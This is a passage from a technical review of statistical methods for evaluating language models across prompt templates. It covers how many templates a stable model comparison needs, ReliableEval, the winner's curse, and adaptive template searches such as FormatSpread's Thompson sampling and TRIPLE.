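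Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, address the problem with a method called Factorized Active Querying, also for questions under a single template. They describe each earlier language model and each question by a short list of numbers, fitted so that a model's list and a question's list together predict whether the model answers that question correctly. For a new model, they choose questions one at a time, favouring those whose results are uncertain or would improve the predictions, and update the model's list after each answer.

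If $q_t(j)$ is the chance of choosing question $j$ at step $t$, the choice of question $j_t$ contributes

$$\phi_t = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat p_j + \frac{Y_{j_t}-\hat p_{j_t}}{J\,q_t(j_t)}$$

to the final average. Dividing by $q_t$ gives more weight to questions the procedure rarely selects. Averaged over all possible choices, the correction exactly cancels the error in the predictions, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. With enough questions, the confidence intervals are also valid whether or not the underlying model is correct.

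Wu and colleagues used results from about 4,400 models, treating the older half as history and testing on the newer half. With complete histories, their intervals were as narrow as those from random samples four to five times as large. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions gave intervals about as narrow as 7,500 random ones would. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy. However, splitting models by date is a less demanding test than training only on weak models and testing on strong ones. Without earlier results or other useful information, Wu and colleagues expect no gain over random sampling.

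An evaluator could in principle apply this method to each template separately. With 100 templates and 300 questions each, about the smallest budget Wu and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, this would take 30,000 calls, as many as 2.5 full evaluations under one template. If each answer were still as informative as four answers to randomly chosen questions, a template's score would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Sorting the scores would still exaggerate the spread, but a true standard deviation of 3 points would appear as only 3.3. The calculation assumes that earlier results, usually collected under one template, predict which questions a new model will get right under all the others. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

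## How many templates does a stable model comparison need?

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better, but the estimators described so far cover only one model at a time. An evaluator can compare two models by their mean scores over a sample of templates. The number of templates needed depends on how much scores vary between templates, how far apart the two models' means are, and whether both models run on the same templates. Suppose that the templates are a random sample from a large population and that, to leave question noise aside, every template runs on the same full list of questions.

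### The variance of a difference

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the scores of the two models under template $i$, and let $D_i = A_i - B_i$. Across templates, the scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of a single difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_i) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

Averaging over $n$ independent templates divides this by $n$. If both models have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference in mean scores has variance

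$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

The correlation is high when templates that help one model also help the other. At $\rho = 1$, every template moves both scores by the same amount, so one template is enough to measure the gap. At $\rho = 0$, sharing templates has no benefit. If each model is tested on its own random templates, the covariance term disappears and the variance of the estimated gap is $2\sigma^2/n$, whatever the correlation.

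Suppose the evaluator tests at the 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the gap is real. The estimated gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap $\Delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}.$$

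For a gap of 2 points, a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.2, the required number of shared templates is $7.85 \times 14.4/4 = 28.3$, which rounds up to 29. With separate templates, each model needs $7.85 \times 18/4 = 35.3$, which rounds up to 36. Using a t-test to account for estimating the standard deviation adds one or two templates. If the evaluator wants the mean over a fixed pool of 100 templates instead of a large population, 23 shared templates are enough, because the sample covers a good part of the pool.

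The answer changes quickly with the inputs. These are the numbers of shared templates at a correlation of 0.2:

| Template standard deviation | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 points | 114 | 29 | 5 |
| 10 points | 1,256 | 314 | 51 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of templates needed, and so does doubling the standard deviation. The entries below ten are too low, because so few templates give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

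### Getting the order right

Ranking the better model first takes fewer templates than finding a significant difference. The table below shows the chance of each, given the same 2-point gap, standard deviation and correlation. The last column assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation.

| Shared templates | Chance that the weaker model ranks first | Chance of a significant result for the better model |
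|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% |
| 5 | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 65% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 96% |

A leaderboard that used a single template would rank these two models in the wrong order 30% of the time. Using ten templates would reduce that to 5%, although the difference between the models' scores would usually not be statistically significant.

Ranking many models takes more templates than comparing two. If ten models are spaced 2 points apart, then with ten templates each of the nine neighbouring pairs has a 5% chance of being reversed, or about 0.4 reversed pairs on average. To test all 45 pairs while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% by 45 to get the significance threshold for each pair. This raises the required number of templates from 29 to 61.

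### Do the same templates help different models?

Messing splits the effect of a prompt into a part common to all models and a part specific to each model. If the common part has variance $\sigma_c^2$ and the specific part $\sigma_m^2$, then

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2}.$$

In the worked case, the total variance of 9 consists of 1.8 that the models have in common and 7.2 specific to each model. Testing the models on the same templates cancels the 1.8, but only adding more templates can reduce the 7.2. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about models that grade answers. When a judge favours one system over another, only adding more judges, not more questions, will average out the preference.

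The available evidence suggests that the correlation between two models' scores across formats is low. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats in which one scored worse than the other on one model, and checked whether the order was the same on a second model. It was the same less than 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, 62% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, and 56% to a correlation of 0.2. Noise in the scores moves the measured percentage closer to 50%, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher.

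*Mind Your Format* (2024) listed the ten best of 30 templates for each of 19 base models. For each pair of models, it divided the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. The ratio exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs, and two random lists of ten would give about 0.2. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) found ratios often below 0.2 between GPT models from different series.

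Those models are old, but a test with newer ones gave a similar result. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they affected each model's responses and compared the rankings between models. The correlation was −0.04 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3, and 0.12 between Phi-3 and Llama-3-70B. The exception was a correlation of 0.44 between o3 and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI. These figures are only a rough guide, because changing a single adjective is a narrow kind of template change. The 2-point gap would require 20 shared templates at a correlation of 0.44 and 36 at a correlation of zero.

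Sharing templates may therefore save only a modest number of runs, but it takes no extra work. It also prevents one model from getting an easier set of templates by luck or by the developer's choice.

### How often rankings changed in *State of What Art?*

Mizrahi and colleagues ran the largest early study of how paraphrasing instructions affects model rankings, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and about 5,000 paraphrases. The models are now old. Sixteen were open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, such as Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna, and the other four were OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

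For each task, they used Kendall's W to measure how well different instructions agreed on the order of the models. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. Another 14 BIG-bench tasks had 7 to 12 instructions each, which people wrote after the models were trained. Agreement on these tasks ranged from 0.32 to 0.91, so the disagreements were not limited to machine-written paraphrases.

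In 15 of the 25 LMentry and BIG-bench Hard tasks, at least one pair of instruction paraphrases ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. This result describes only the worst of the more than 15,000 pairs that 175 paraphrases form, so it is little evidence that typical pairs disagree this much.

Some small wording changes had opposite effects on different models' accuracy. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Comparing the two models under only one of these wordings would have shown little about which was better at the task.

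Mizrahi and colleagues also ranked the models by the summary scores described earlier. On most tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by mean or maximum. Accurately estimating the maximum takes far more templates than estimating the mean.

They do not say how many paraphrases are enough. For the OpenAI models, they estimated the mean by drawing a random paraphrase for each question and repeating the pass 20 times, a number they chose from the results of the open models. Each pass used many templates, so 20 passes does not mean 20 templates. They also found that removing the 10% to 16% of paraphrases that a human reviewer had judged incorrect barely changed the rankings. For rankings by mean score, the average rank correlation before and after was about 0.98. This is encouraging for generating templates automatically, but the pools were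 still large after the removal, so the result is only weak evidence about small samples.

Kendall's W does allow a rough estimate. When there are many templates, W is close to the average correlation between the model rankings from two single templates. If an evaluator averages each model's rank over $n$ templates, and a colleague does the same with another $n$, the correlation between the two sets of averages is approximately

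$$r_n = \frac{nW}{1+(n-1)W}.$$

Psychologists use this formula, called the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how a test's reliability grows with its length. To reach a correlation of 0.9, the LMentry task with the lowest agreement would need 25 templates and the one with the highest would need 8. On BIG-bench Hard, the range would be 2 to 6. At that correlation, the overall order of the models is fairly stable, but two models with nearly equal scores could still change places.

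### ReliableEval's definition of a reliable evaluation

Lior and colleagues start from the precision of each model's own score instead of the gap between models. They estimate two moments, the mean $\mu_1$ and the variance $\mu_2$ of a model's scores over all prompts with the same meaning. A sample $S'$ of $n$ prompt variants is reliable if, for both moments,

$$P\left(|\mu_k(S') - \mu_k| > \varepsilon\right) < \delta.$$

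They set the margin $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, or one percentage point for the mean, and the failure probability $\delta$ to 0.1. Since nobody can run every possible variant, they estimate the required number with a reference model:

1. Run the reference model under 100 random variants and treat the results as if they were the whole population.
2. For each $n$ from 1 to 100, draw subsets of $n$ variants and record how far each subset's mean and variance are from the values for all 100.
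3. Find the 95th percentile of these distances for each $n$.
4. Choose the smallest $n$ at which the 95th percentile is no larger than $\varepsilon$.
5. Run every other model under that many variants.

The 95th percentile leaves a 5% chance of exceeding the margin, so the procedure is stricter than the definition's 10%.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the reference model, the number of templates needed differed between benchmarks, and other models converged at different rates on the same benchmark. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B converged more slowly, so Lior and colleagues suggest in their preprint that a small model can give a safe upper limit on the number of templates a larger one needs. This could save a lot of money, since they put the cost of running Llama-3.3-70B at $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each of the other four models.

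The table gives each model's mean score on all three benchmarks, followed by the standard deviation in points, which is the square root of the reported variance.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41%, 3.0 | 47%, 1.7 | 85%, below 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38%, 3.2 | 27%, 1.0 | 79%, 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29%, 7.1 | 37%, 1.4 | 75%, 5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43%, 2.0 | 37%, 7.0 | 86%, below 0.7 |
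| Grok-3 | 47%, 1.7 | 43%, 1.4 | 86%, 1.0 |

The number of templates needed depends heavily on the model. For a margin of error of one point at 95% confidence, a model whose score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points across templates needs about $(1.96\,\sigma)^2$ templates. On GPQA-Diamond, that is 12 for Grok-3, 39 for Llama-3.3-70B and 196 for DeepSeek-V3.

However, the ReliableEval procedure cannot return 196, because it treats 100 variants as the whole population. It therefore assumes that a subset of 100 has no error, and it makes smaller subsets seem more accurate than they are. For Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA-Diamond, it would probably return about 28 variants when 39 are needed. With 28 variants, the margin for DeepSeek-V3 would be 2.6 points instead of one. A number chosen using one model is safe to use for another only if the other model's scores vary no more.

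The condition on the variance has almost no effect, because the allowed error of 0.01 is about twice the largest variance in the table, 0.0051. For GPT-4o on GPQA-Diamond, an estimate of zero would be within the margin. In practice, the mean determines the required number, and an evaluator who wants to estimate the variance accurately needs a separate, much smaller margin for it.

Some of the measured variance does not come from templates. For SimpleQA, Lior and colleagues drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000 for every variant. At these accuracy levels, redrawing alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points. Four of the five models had standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.7, so their results are weak evidence that the wording mattered. GPT-4o also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which adds variation between runs.

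A reliable mean for each model does not guarantee a reliable comparison. With a template standard deviation of 3 points, the one-point margin for each mean requires 35 templates. If the correlation between the models' scores is 0.2, that is enough to detect a gap of about 1.8 points with 80% power. Models can still be compared when their score ranges overlap. In the worked case, two models whose means differ by 2 points overlap heavily, but 29 templates are usually enough to separate them.

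In a real example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 2 points apart on GPQA-Diamond. Given their standard deviations and the same assumed correlation, comparing them would require 21 shared templates. That would establish which model is better on these 198 questions, but not on new questions of the same kind, because 2 points is a difference of only four questions.

### Templates and repeated runs

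Research papers often use "prompt" for the whole input, including the question. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), for example, uses "between-prompt variance" to mean variation between questions, and reduces "within-prompt variance" by sampling repeated answers to the same input. A recommendation to use more samples per prompt in this sense doesn't concern the number of templates.

The two numbers affect the result differently. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a model's benchmark score when the same template runs again, and let $r$ be the number of runs per template. If both models share $n$ templates, then

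$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n} + \frac{2\tau^2}{nr}.$$

Repeated runs reduce only the right-hand term. Suppose $\tau$ is 1.5 points and the evaluator can run 30 passes through the benchmark for each model. The last column shows the standard error the evaluator would report if they counted only the variation between repeated runs.

| Templates | Runs per template | True standard error of the gap | Standard error from run noise alone |
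|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 3 | 10 | 2.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 30 | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

An evaluator who runs one template 30 times would report an error almost ten times too small. For the same number of passes, new templates reduce the error more than repeated runs whenever $\rho$ is below 1. In the worked case, run noise raises the number of templates needed from 29 to 38 if the evaluator runs each template only once.

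Some repeats are still necessary to measure the run noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per combination of system, question and judge, because a single run can't separate a real interaction from noise.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave judge models five wordings of the same grading instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At a temperature close to zero, five identical runs had a kappa of 0.89, while the overall average across different wordings was 0.24 in one part of the paper and 0.40 in another. At a temperature of 0.7, identical runs had a kappa of only 0.39. If the researchers had tested each wording only once at that temperature, they could easily have mistaken run noise for an effect of wording.

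*AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far models' descriptions of imagined creatures depart from familiar creatures, compared model rankings under an original prompt and five paraphrases. Most of the 15 pairs of rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but few met its criterion for stable rankings. *AlienBench* notes that sampling noise may partly explain why, since each model gave only ten responses per wording. More responses per wording would show whether the rankings depend on the prompt.

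### Finding the number for a new comparison

Few studies directly measure how model rankings stabilize as templates are added. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, made a similar measurement, but its 50 prompts are test questions, not templates. It ranked the models on random subsets of the prompts and compared each ranking with the one from all 50. The average correlation reached 0.97 at 40 prompts and was exactly 1 at 50, because a subset of 50 is the full set. The 0.97 also overstates the ranking's stability, because the two rankings share 40 prompts.

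No fixed number of templates suits every comparison. Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt variants on MMLU, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With that spread, the formula gives two templates for a 2-point gap, and the choice of questions would be the main source of error. If DeepSeek-V3 were 2 points from a model with a standard deviation of 3 on GPQA-Diamond, the formula would give 101 templates, or 404 for a 1-point gap. The number also depends on the population of templates, since varying only the punctuation may produce a much smaller spread than also varying the wording.

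An evaluator can find a suitable number with a small pilot:

1. Write down the rule for generating templates and the smallest gap $\Delta$ that would matter in practice.
2. Draw ten templates at random and run both models under each of them, using the questions planned for the main comparison.
3. Subtract one model's score from the other's under each template, and compute the standard deviation $s_D$ of the ten differences.
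4. Calculate $n = 7.85\,s_D^2/\Delta^2$ and multiply it by 1.67.
5. Draw the remaining templates by the same rule, run both models under them and analyse all the templates together.

The evaluator doesn't need to estimate $\sigma$ and $\rho$ separately, because the pilot differences already reflect both. The differences also include the run noise, so adding it again would count it twice. If $s_D$ is 3.8 points and $\Delta$ is 2, the formula gives 29 templates before the multiplication and 48 after.

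The factor of 1.67 is a safety margin, because a standard deviation estimated from ten templates is imprecise. If the true value is 3.8, the estimate could easily be 3 or 5. With this margin, about four pilots in five lead to enough templates. A pilot with 20 templates needs a factor of only 1.39.

The gap observed in the pilot is a poor choice for $\Delta$. With ten templates and an $s_D$ of 3.8, the observed gap has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a true gap of 2 could appear as 0.8 or 3.2. The formula gives 178 templates for a gap of 0.8 and 12 for a gap of 3.2.

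A pilot with fewer questions than the main comparison would inflate $s_D$. With the chance variance of 0.05 per answer from the running example, a pilot on 100 questions would add 10 to the variance of each difference and raise the calculated number of templates from 29 to 48, before the safety factor. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that prompt rankings for versions of Mistral, Phi and Qwen still changed between random seeds with 200 questions, more so on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K than on MMLU. A small pilot can therefore help set the number of templates, but the evaluator should not use it to discard templates that seem bad.

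After the main run, the evaluator can draw new samples of the same size from the templates, with replacement, and count how often the ranking stays the same. Unlike the subsets in *WorldJen*, these samples do not become identical to the full set as they grow. If the interval for the gap still includes zero, the evaluator should publish the gap with its interval. Adding templates and retesting until the difference is significant would raise the chance of a false positive above 5%.

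## How can the best and worst templates be estimated?

An evaluator can't tell from a mean score how badly a model does with a careless prompt, or how well it does with the best one available. Both ends of the distribution are harder to estimate than the middle, even when the evaluator knows every template's score exactly. Suppose the templates are a random sample from a large population whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 templates, the standard error is about 0.4 points for the median and about 0.6 points for the 5% quantile. Only about five of the 100 templates fall below the 5% quantile, so its estimate depends on very few scores. Estimating it as precisely as the median would require nearly three times as many templates.

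A small sample may contain no template from the tail at all. Each random template has a 95% chance of falling outside the worst 5%, so the chance that $n$ templates include at least one from the worst 5% is $1-0.95^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} = 58.4,$$

so the evaluator needs 59 templates. Including at least one template from the worst 5% and one from the best 5% takes 72, and reaching the worst 1% takes 299. If the target is a fixed pool of 100, where the worst 5% is exactly five templates, a sample of 45 is enough.

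The lowest score among 59 templates is a cautious lower bound on the 5% quantile, because it lies at or below that quantile in 95% of samples. It is too low on average to be a good estimate of the quantile, averaging about 63% in the example, where the quantile is 65%.

As noted earlier, the minimum and maximum also move apart as the evaluator adds templates. The table shows by how much in this example:

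| Number of templates | Expected lowest score | Expected highest score | 5% and 95% quantiles of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.4% | 74.6% | 65% and 75% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 77.5% | 65% and 75% |
| 1,000 | 60.3% | 79.7% | 65% and 75% |

If one evaluator tests a model with 10 templates and another tests the same model with 1,000, the best scores they report would differ by about five points even if neither made a mistake.

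### The winner's score is too high

The table assumes exact scores. Noise makes the highest measured score too high and the lowest too low, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Noise distorts the quantiles of plain averages in the same way.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average size of the error when the best of $K$ candidates is chosen on fresh data:

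$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h)\,s\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between templates, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 templates, $\kappa_K$ is about 2.5.

Suppose the evaluator runs each of 100 templates on 100 questions from a very large benchmark, with the disagreement rates of the running example. The true standard deviation is 3 points. If every template gets its own questions, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so $s$ is 5.5 and $h$ is 0.3. If all the templates share the same questions, the noise that affects their order has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, so $s$ is about 3.7 and $h$ is about 0.64.

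| | Separate questions | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured score | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Winner's true score | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| True score of the best template | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The shared-question figures leave out the common shift, which would move all the measured scores up or down together by about 4 points.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the choice among treatments in randomised experiments, distinguishes several errors that people often confuse. With shared questions, the winning template's measured score is 3.4 points above its own true score, an error that matters to a developer who plans to use that template. The measured score is only 1.9 points above the true score of the best template, which matters to someone estimating the maximum. The chosen template's true score is 1.5 points below that of the best one, a loss called regret. Regret depends only on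 true scores, so an evaluator can have low regret and still publish a badly inflated score.

The winner's curse can occur even when comparing only two templates. Suppose a developer tries a new template and keeps it only if it scores higher than the current one. If the new template is actually 2 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points, the developer will keep it about 16% of the time. In those cases it will appear about 1 point better on average, which overestimates the difference by about 3 points.

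The usual remedy is to choose the template on one set of questions and measure its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the second set is needed because the researcher has used the first to pick a winner, whereas in ordinary machine learning it guards against the model memorising its training data. Here the language model is not trained on the questions, so there is no danger of that. The score on the second set is an unbiased estimate for the chosen template, but on average it will be lower than the true score of the best template in the pool, since the choice may have been wrong.

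### A grammar of formats

If calls are spread evenly over hundreds of templates, most go to templates that are clearly neither the best nor the worst. FormatSpread, which Sclar and colleagues introduced with their study of formatting, instead directs most calls to the templates likely to be best or worst. It draws the formats from the grammar mentioned earlier.

The basic unit of the grammar is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the text. A chosen spacer joins the fields. For example, "Passage: {text} || Answer: {text}" has two fields with the same separator, joined by a pair of vertical bars. Lists of options can also vary in other ways, including six numbering styles (such as capital letters or Roman numerals) and several kinds of brackets around the number. Descriptors can change only in capitalisation, so that all the formats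 keep the same meaning.

Some rules prevent combinations that people would be unlikely to write. For instance, if the fields are on one line, no separator within them may contain a line break. If the original format uses the same separator in two places, both must change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must change to match.

FormatSpread draws formats at random and treats them as separate candidates, because a search that altered one element at a time and kept any change that helped would often get stuck. Sclar and colleagues tested this by making two successive single changes to a format and checking whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did so for 32.4% of the sequences on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected if the three accuracies were in random order. If each change had added or subtracted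 a fixed amount, the figure should have been closer to half.

The evaluator also can't save effort by reusing the worst templates found for another model. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) looked for paraphrases that were among the worst for every model it tested and found almost none.

### Thompson sampling, round by round

The search is an example of a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and running it on a batch of questions reveals a little about its accuracy. FormatSpread works as follows:

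1. Draw a random set of formats from the grammar and fix a total number of calls.
2. Give each format a Beta distribution that describes what is known about its accuracy. At the start, all of them are centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
3. Draw one random value from each format's distribution.
4. Run the format with the highest draw on a batch of questions it has not yet seen.
5. Add the number of correct answers to the first parameter of its Beta distribution and the number of wrong answers to the second.
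6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until half the calls are gone.
7. Use the other half to look for the worst format by choosing the lowest draw each time, keeping all the earlier results.

Choosing by random draws is called Thompson sampling. The probability that a format gets the next batch equals the probability that it is the best one, given the answers so far. The search still tries formats with few answers, because their wide distributions sometimes produce high draws, but it almost never tries a format with many poor results.

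The starting distribution is $\text{Beta}(\alpha, 5)$ with $\alpha = 5x/(1-x)$, where $x$ is the original format's accuracy. Sclar and colleagues keep $\alpha$ at 1.1 or above. If $x$ is 50%, every format starts at Beta(5, 5). The invented example below has three templates and batches of 20 questions, with four rounds of searching for the best template and one for the worst.

| Round | Looking for | Draws for A, B and C | Template run | Correct out of 20 | Its new distribution |
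|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best | 0.58, 0.44, 0.51 | A | 9 | Beta(14, 16), mean 47% |
| 2 | Best | 0.43, 0.49, 0.62 | C | 14 | Beta(19, 11), mean 63% |
| 3 | Best | 0.50, 0.66, 0.60 | B | 11 | Beta(16, 14), mean 53% |
| 4 | Best | 0.45, 0.52, 0.67 | C | 12 | Beta(31, 19), mean 62% |
| 5 | Worst | 0.41, 0.56, 0.63 | A | 8 | Beta(22, 28), mean 44% |

In round 3, template B gets a batch although C has the higher mean, because B's distribution is still wide. After round 4, a draw for B would exceed a draw for C about one time in five, so B could still get another batch. By the end, A and C have 40 answers each, and B, the middle template, has 20.

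### FormatSpread's budget and error

Sclar and colleagues tested the search on 31 tasks, using batches of 20 questions to estimate the spread among 320 formats. With 51,200 calls, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the calls evenly gave an error of 4 points.

A third method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), had an error of 11 points. At each step, it runs the format with the highest sum of observed accuracy and a bonus that is larger for formats with fewer answers. The bonus was probably far too large. With the setting used, a format with 80 answers late in the search for the best one would still get a bonus of about 60 percentage points, much more than the difference in accuracy between most formats. That would make UCB spread its calls almost evenly, though it doesn't explain why UCB did worse than even sampling.

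These budgets are much larger than PromptEval's. On a task with 1,000 questions, the size that Sclar and colleagues assume for their datasets, 51,200 calls would equal 51 single-template evaluations and fill 16% of the table. They also report an error of 2 points after exploring 5% of the table for a task with 2,500 questions, which is 40,000 calls, or 16 single-template evaluations. FormatSpread makes more sense when the evaluator needs to find the best and worst templates in a large pool and calls are cheap.

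The reported errors also leave out the winner's curse, because Sclar and colleagues used the search only to choose the two formats and then computed the spread from all the available data for both. An evaluator who uses the two scores from the search itself will tend to overstate the spread. Running the two chosen formats on all the remaining questions solves this and takes at most 2,000 further calls on a 1,000-question task. The resulting spread can only be too small, since the search may have missed a more extreme format.

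Sclar and colleagues used 320 formats and 40,000 calls per task, and found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B. They graded the two models' answers differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Finding the best template by elimination

Thompson sampling and UCB were designed for problems where the result of every pull matters, such as showing advertisements to real customers. An evaluator choosing a template cares only about which template the search selects, not how well the model scores during the search. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* that methods built for that goal are more suitable, and they call their framework TRIPLE.

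The simplest version uses sequential halving. It divides the calls into equal phases, tests all the remaining templates equally in each phase, and drops the half with the lower averages. With 30 templates and 150 calls, the phases are:

| Phase | Templates remaining | New calls per template | Total answers per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
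| 5 | 2 | 15 | 30 |

Rounding takes the total to 154 calls. Even sampling would give every template five answers, whereas here the two finalists get 30 each.

The first phase is the weak point because it eliminates half the templates after each has answered only one question. Suppose the average template scores 70% and the best scores 77%. About 21 of the 30 templates will answer correctly, and 15 of those will stay. The best template then has only about a 55% chance of surviving, compared with 50% for a random one. Sequential halving at this budget can avoid bad templates, but it can't reliably find the best one when many have similar scores.

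Another version, called continuously reject, checks after every call, rather than in fixed phases, whether the lowest average is far enough below the next-lowest to drop that template. The required gap shrinks as the calls run out.

Shi and colleagues tested these methods on tasks from two collections, with GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. With 30 templates and 150 calls, templates chosen by sequential halving scored 15% higher on average than those chosen by even sampling, for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They scored 5% higher than templates chosen by UCB for GPT-3.5, and 6% higher for Llama 2. These are relative gains on 12 of 47 tasks, selected for being neither too easy nor too hard. Shi and colleagues did not compare TRIPLE with Thompson sampling, so the results don't show whether elimination would improve on FormatSpread.

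Neither of these versions works when there are more templates than calls, because some templates would never be tested. Two other versions use text embeddings to share information between similar templates. The first groups similar templates into clusters, looks for the best cluster and then searches within it. The second, TRIPLE-GSE, fits a function that predicts a template's score from its embedding, and eliminates templates by their predicted scores instead of their averages. With 150 templates and only 100 calls to GPT-3.5, TRIPLE-GSE chose templates that scored 28% higher than those chosen by Bayesian optimisation, an older method that also uses embeddings.

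The gains shrink as the budget grows. In a test with GPT-3.5 and 30 templates, TRIPLE-GSE beat even sampling by 17% with 10 calls per template and by about 8% with 20. With 30, all the methods performed about equally well, and Shi and colleagues conclude that every method can then find the best template. But after 30 answers, the average for a template that gets 70% right still has a standard error of about 8 points. It seems more likely that each method had found one of several good templates whose scores differed little.

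### Adding question difficulty

TRIPLE-GSE predicts a score from the template alone, so a template that happens to get hard questions looks worse than it is. Maia Polo and colleagues combine the same kind of elimination with PromptEval's model, which also estimates question difficulty. After each phase, they refit the model to all the answers so far, estimate every remaining template's score and drop the lowest.

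PromptEval had lower regret than TRIPLE-GSE on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry with each kind of template feature. It also did better than a version of TRIPLE-GSE that used a small neural network in place of logistic regression. Both methods used the same features, so PromptEval's advantage probably comes from accounting for question difficulty.

The covariate version may still eliminate an excellent template early if the features don't capture what makes it good. Average regret can be low even when this happens, because the chosen template may be nearly as good. Maia Polo and colleagues tested only the search for the best template, but an evaluator could search for the worst by reversing the scores.

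### What an adaptive search leaves out

All these searches save calls by neglecting templates that seem unlikely to win, so their results give poor estimates of the rest of the distribution. For example, after sequential halving with 30 templates and 150 calls, 15 templates have only one answer each, so their averages are all either 0% or 100%, and the evaluator can't estimate a 25% quantile from them.

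The overall share of correct answers is not a good estimate of the mean either, because good templates have contributed more answers than bad ones. After the first four rounds of the Thompson sampling example, the model has answered 46 of 80 questions correctly, or 57.5%, but the mean of the three templates' averages (45%, 55% and 65%) is 55%.

A search for the best template can also underestimate a good template that is unlucky early on. If the template gets only 9 of its first 20 questions right, the search may never return to it, and its average will stay at 45%. A template with a lucky start is evaluated more, so its average falls back towards its true value. FormatSpread partly corrects the underestimates when it searches for the worst template, because it then returns to templates with low averages. An evaluator who wants both the extremes and the median needs a balanced sample in addition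 to the search.

### Does the same template win again?

To be useful, the best template on one sample of questions should also be the best, or close to it, on a different sample. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, published in June 2026, tested this with small open versions of Mistral, Phi and Qwen on GSM8K and MMLU. The researchers wrote 20 templates for each benchmark, varying the instructions, reasoning cues and answer format. They ran all 20 on the same random subsets of questions, using five different subsets for each size of 50, 100 and 200 questions.

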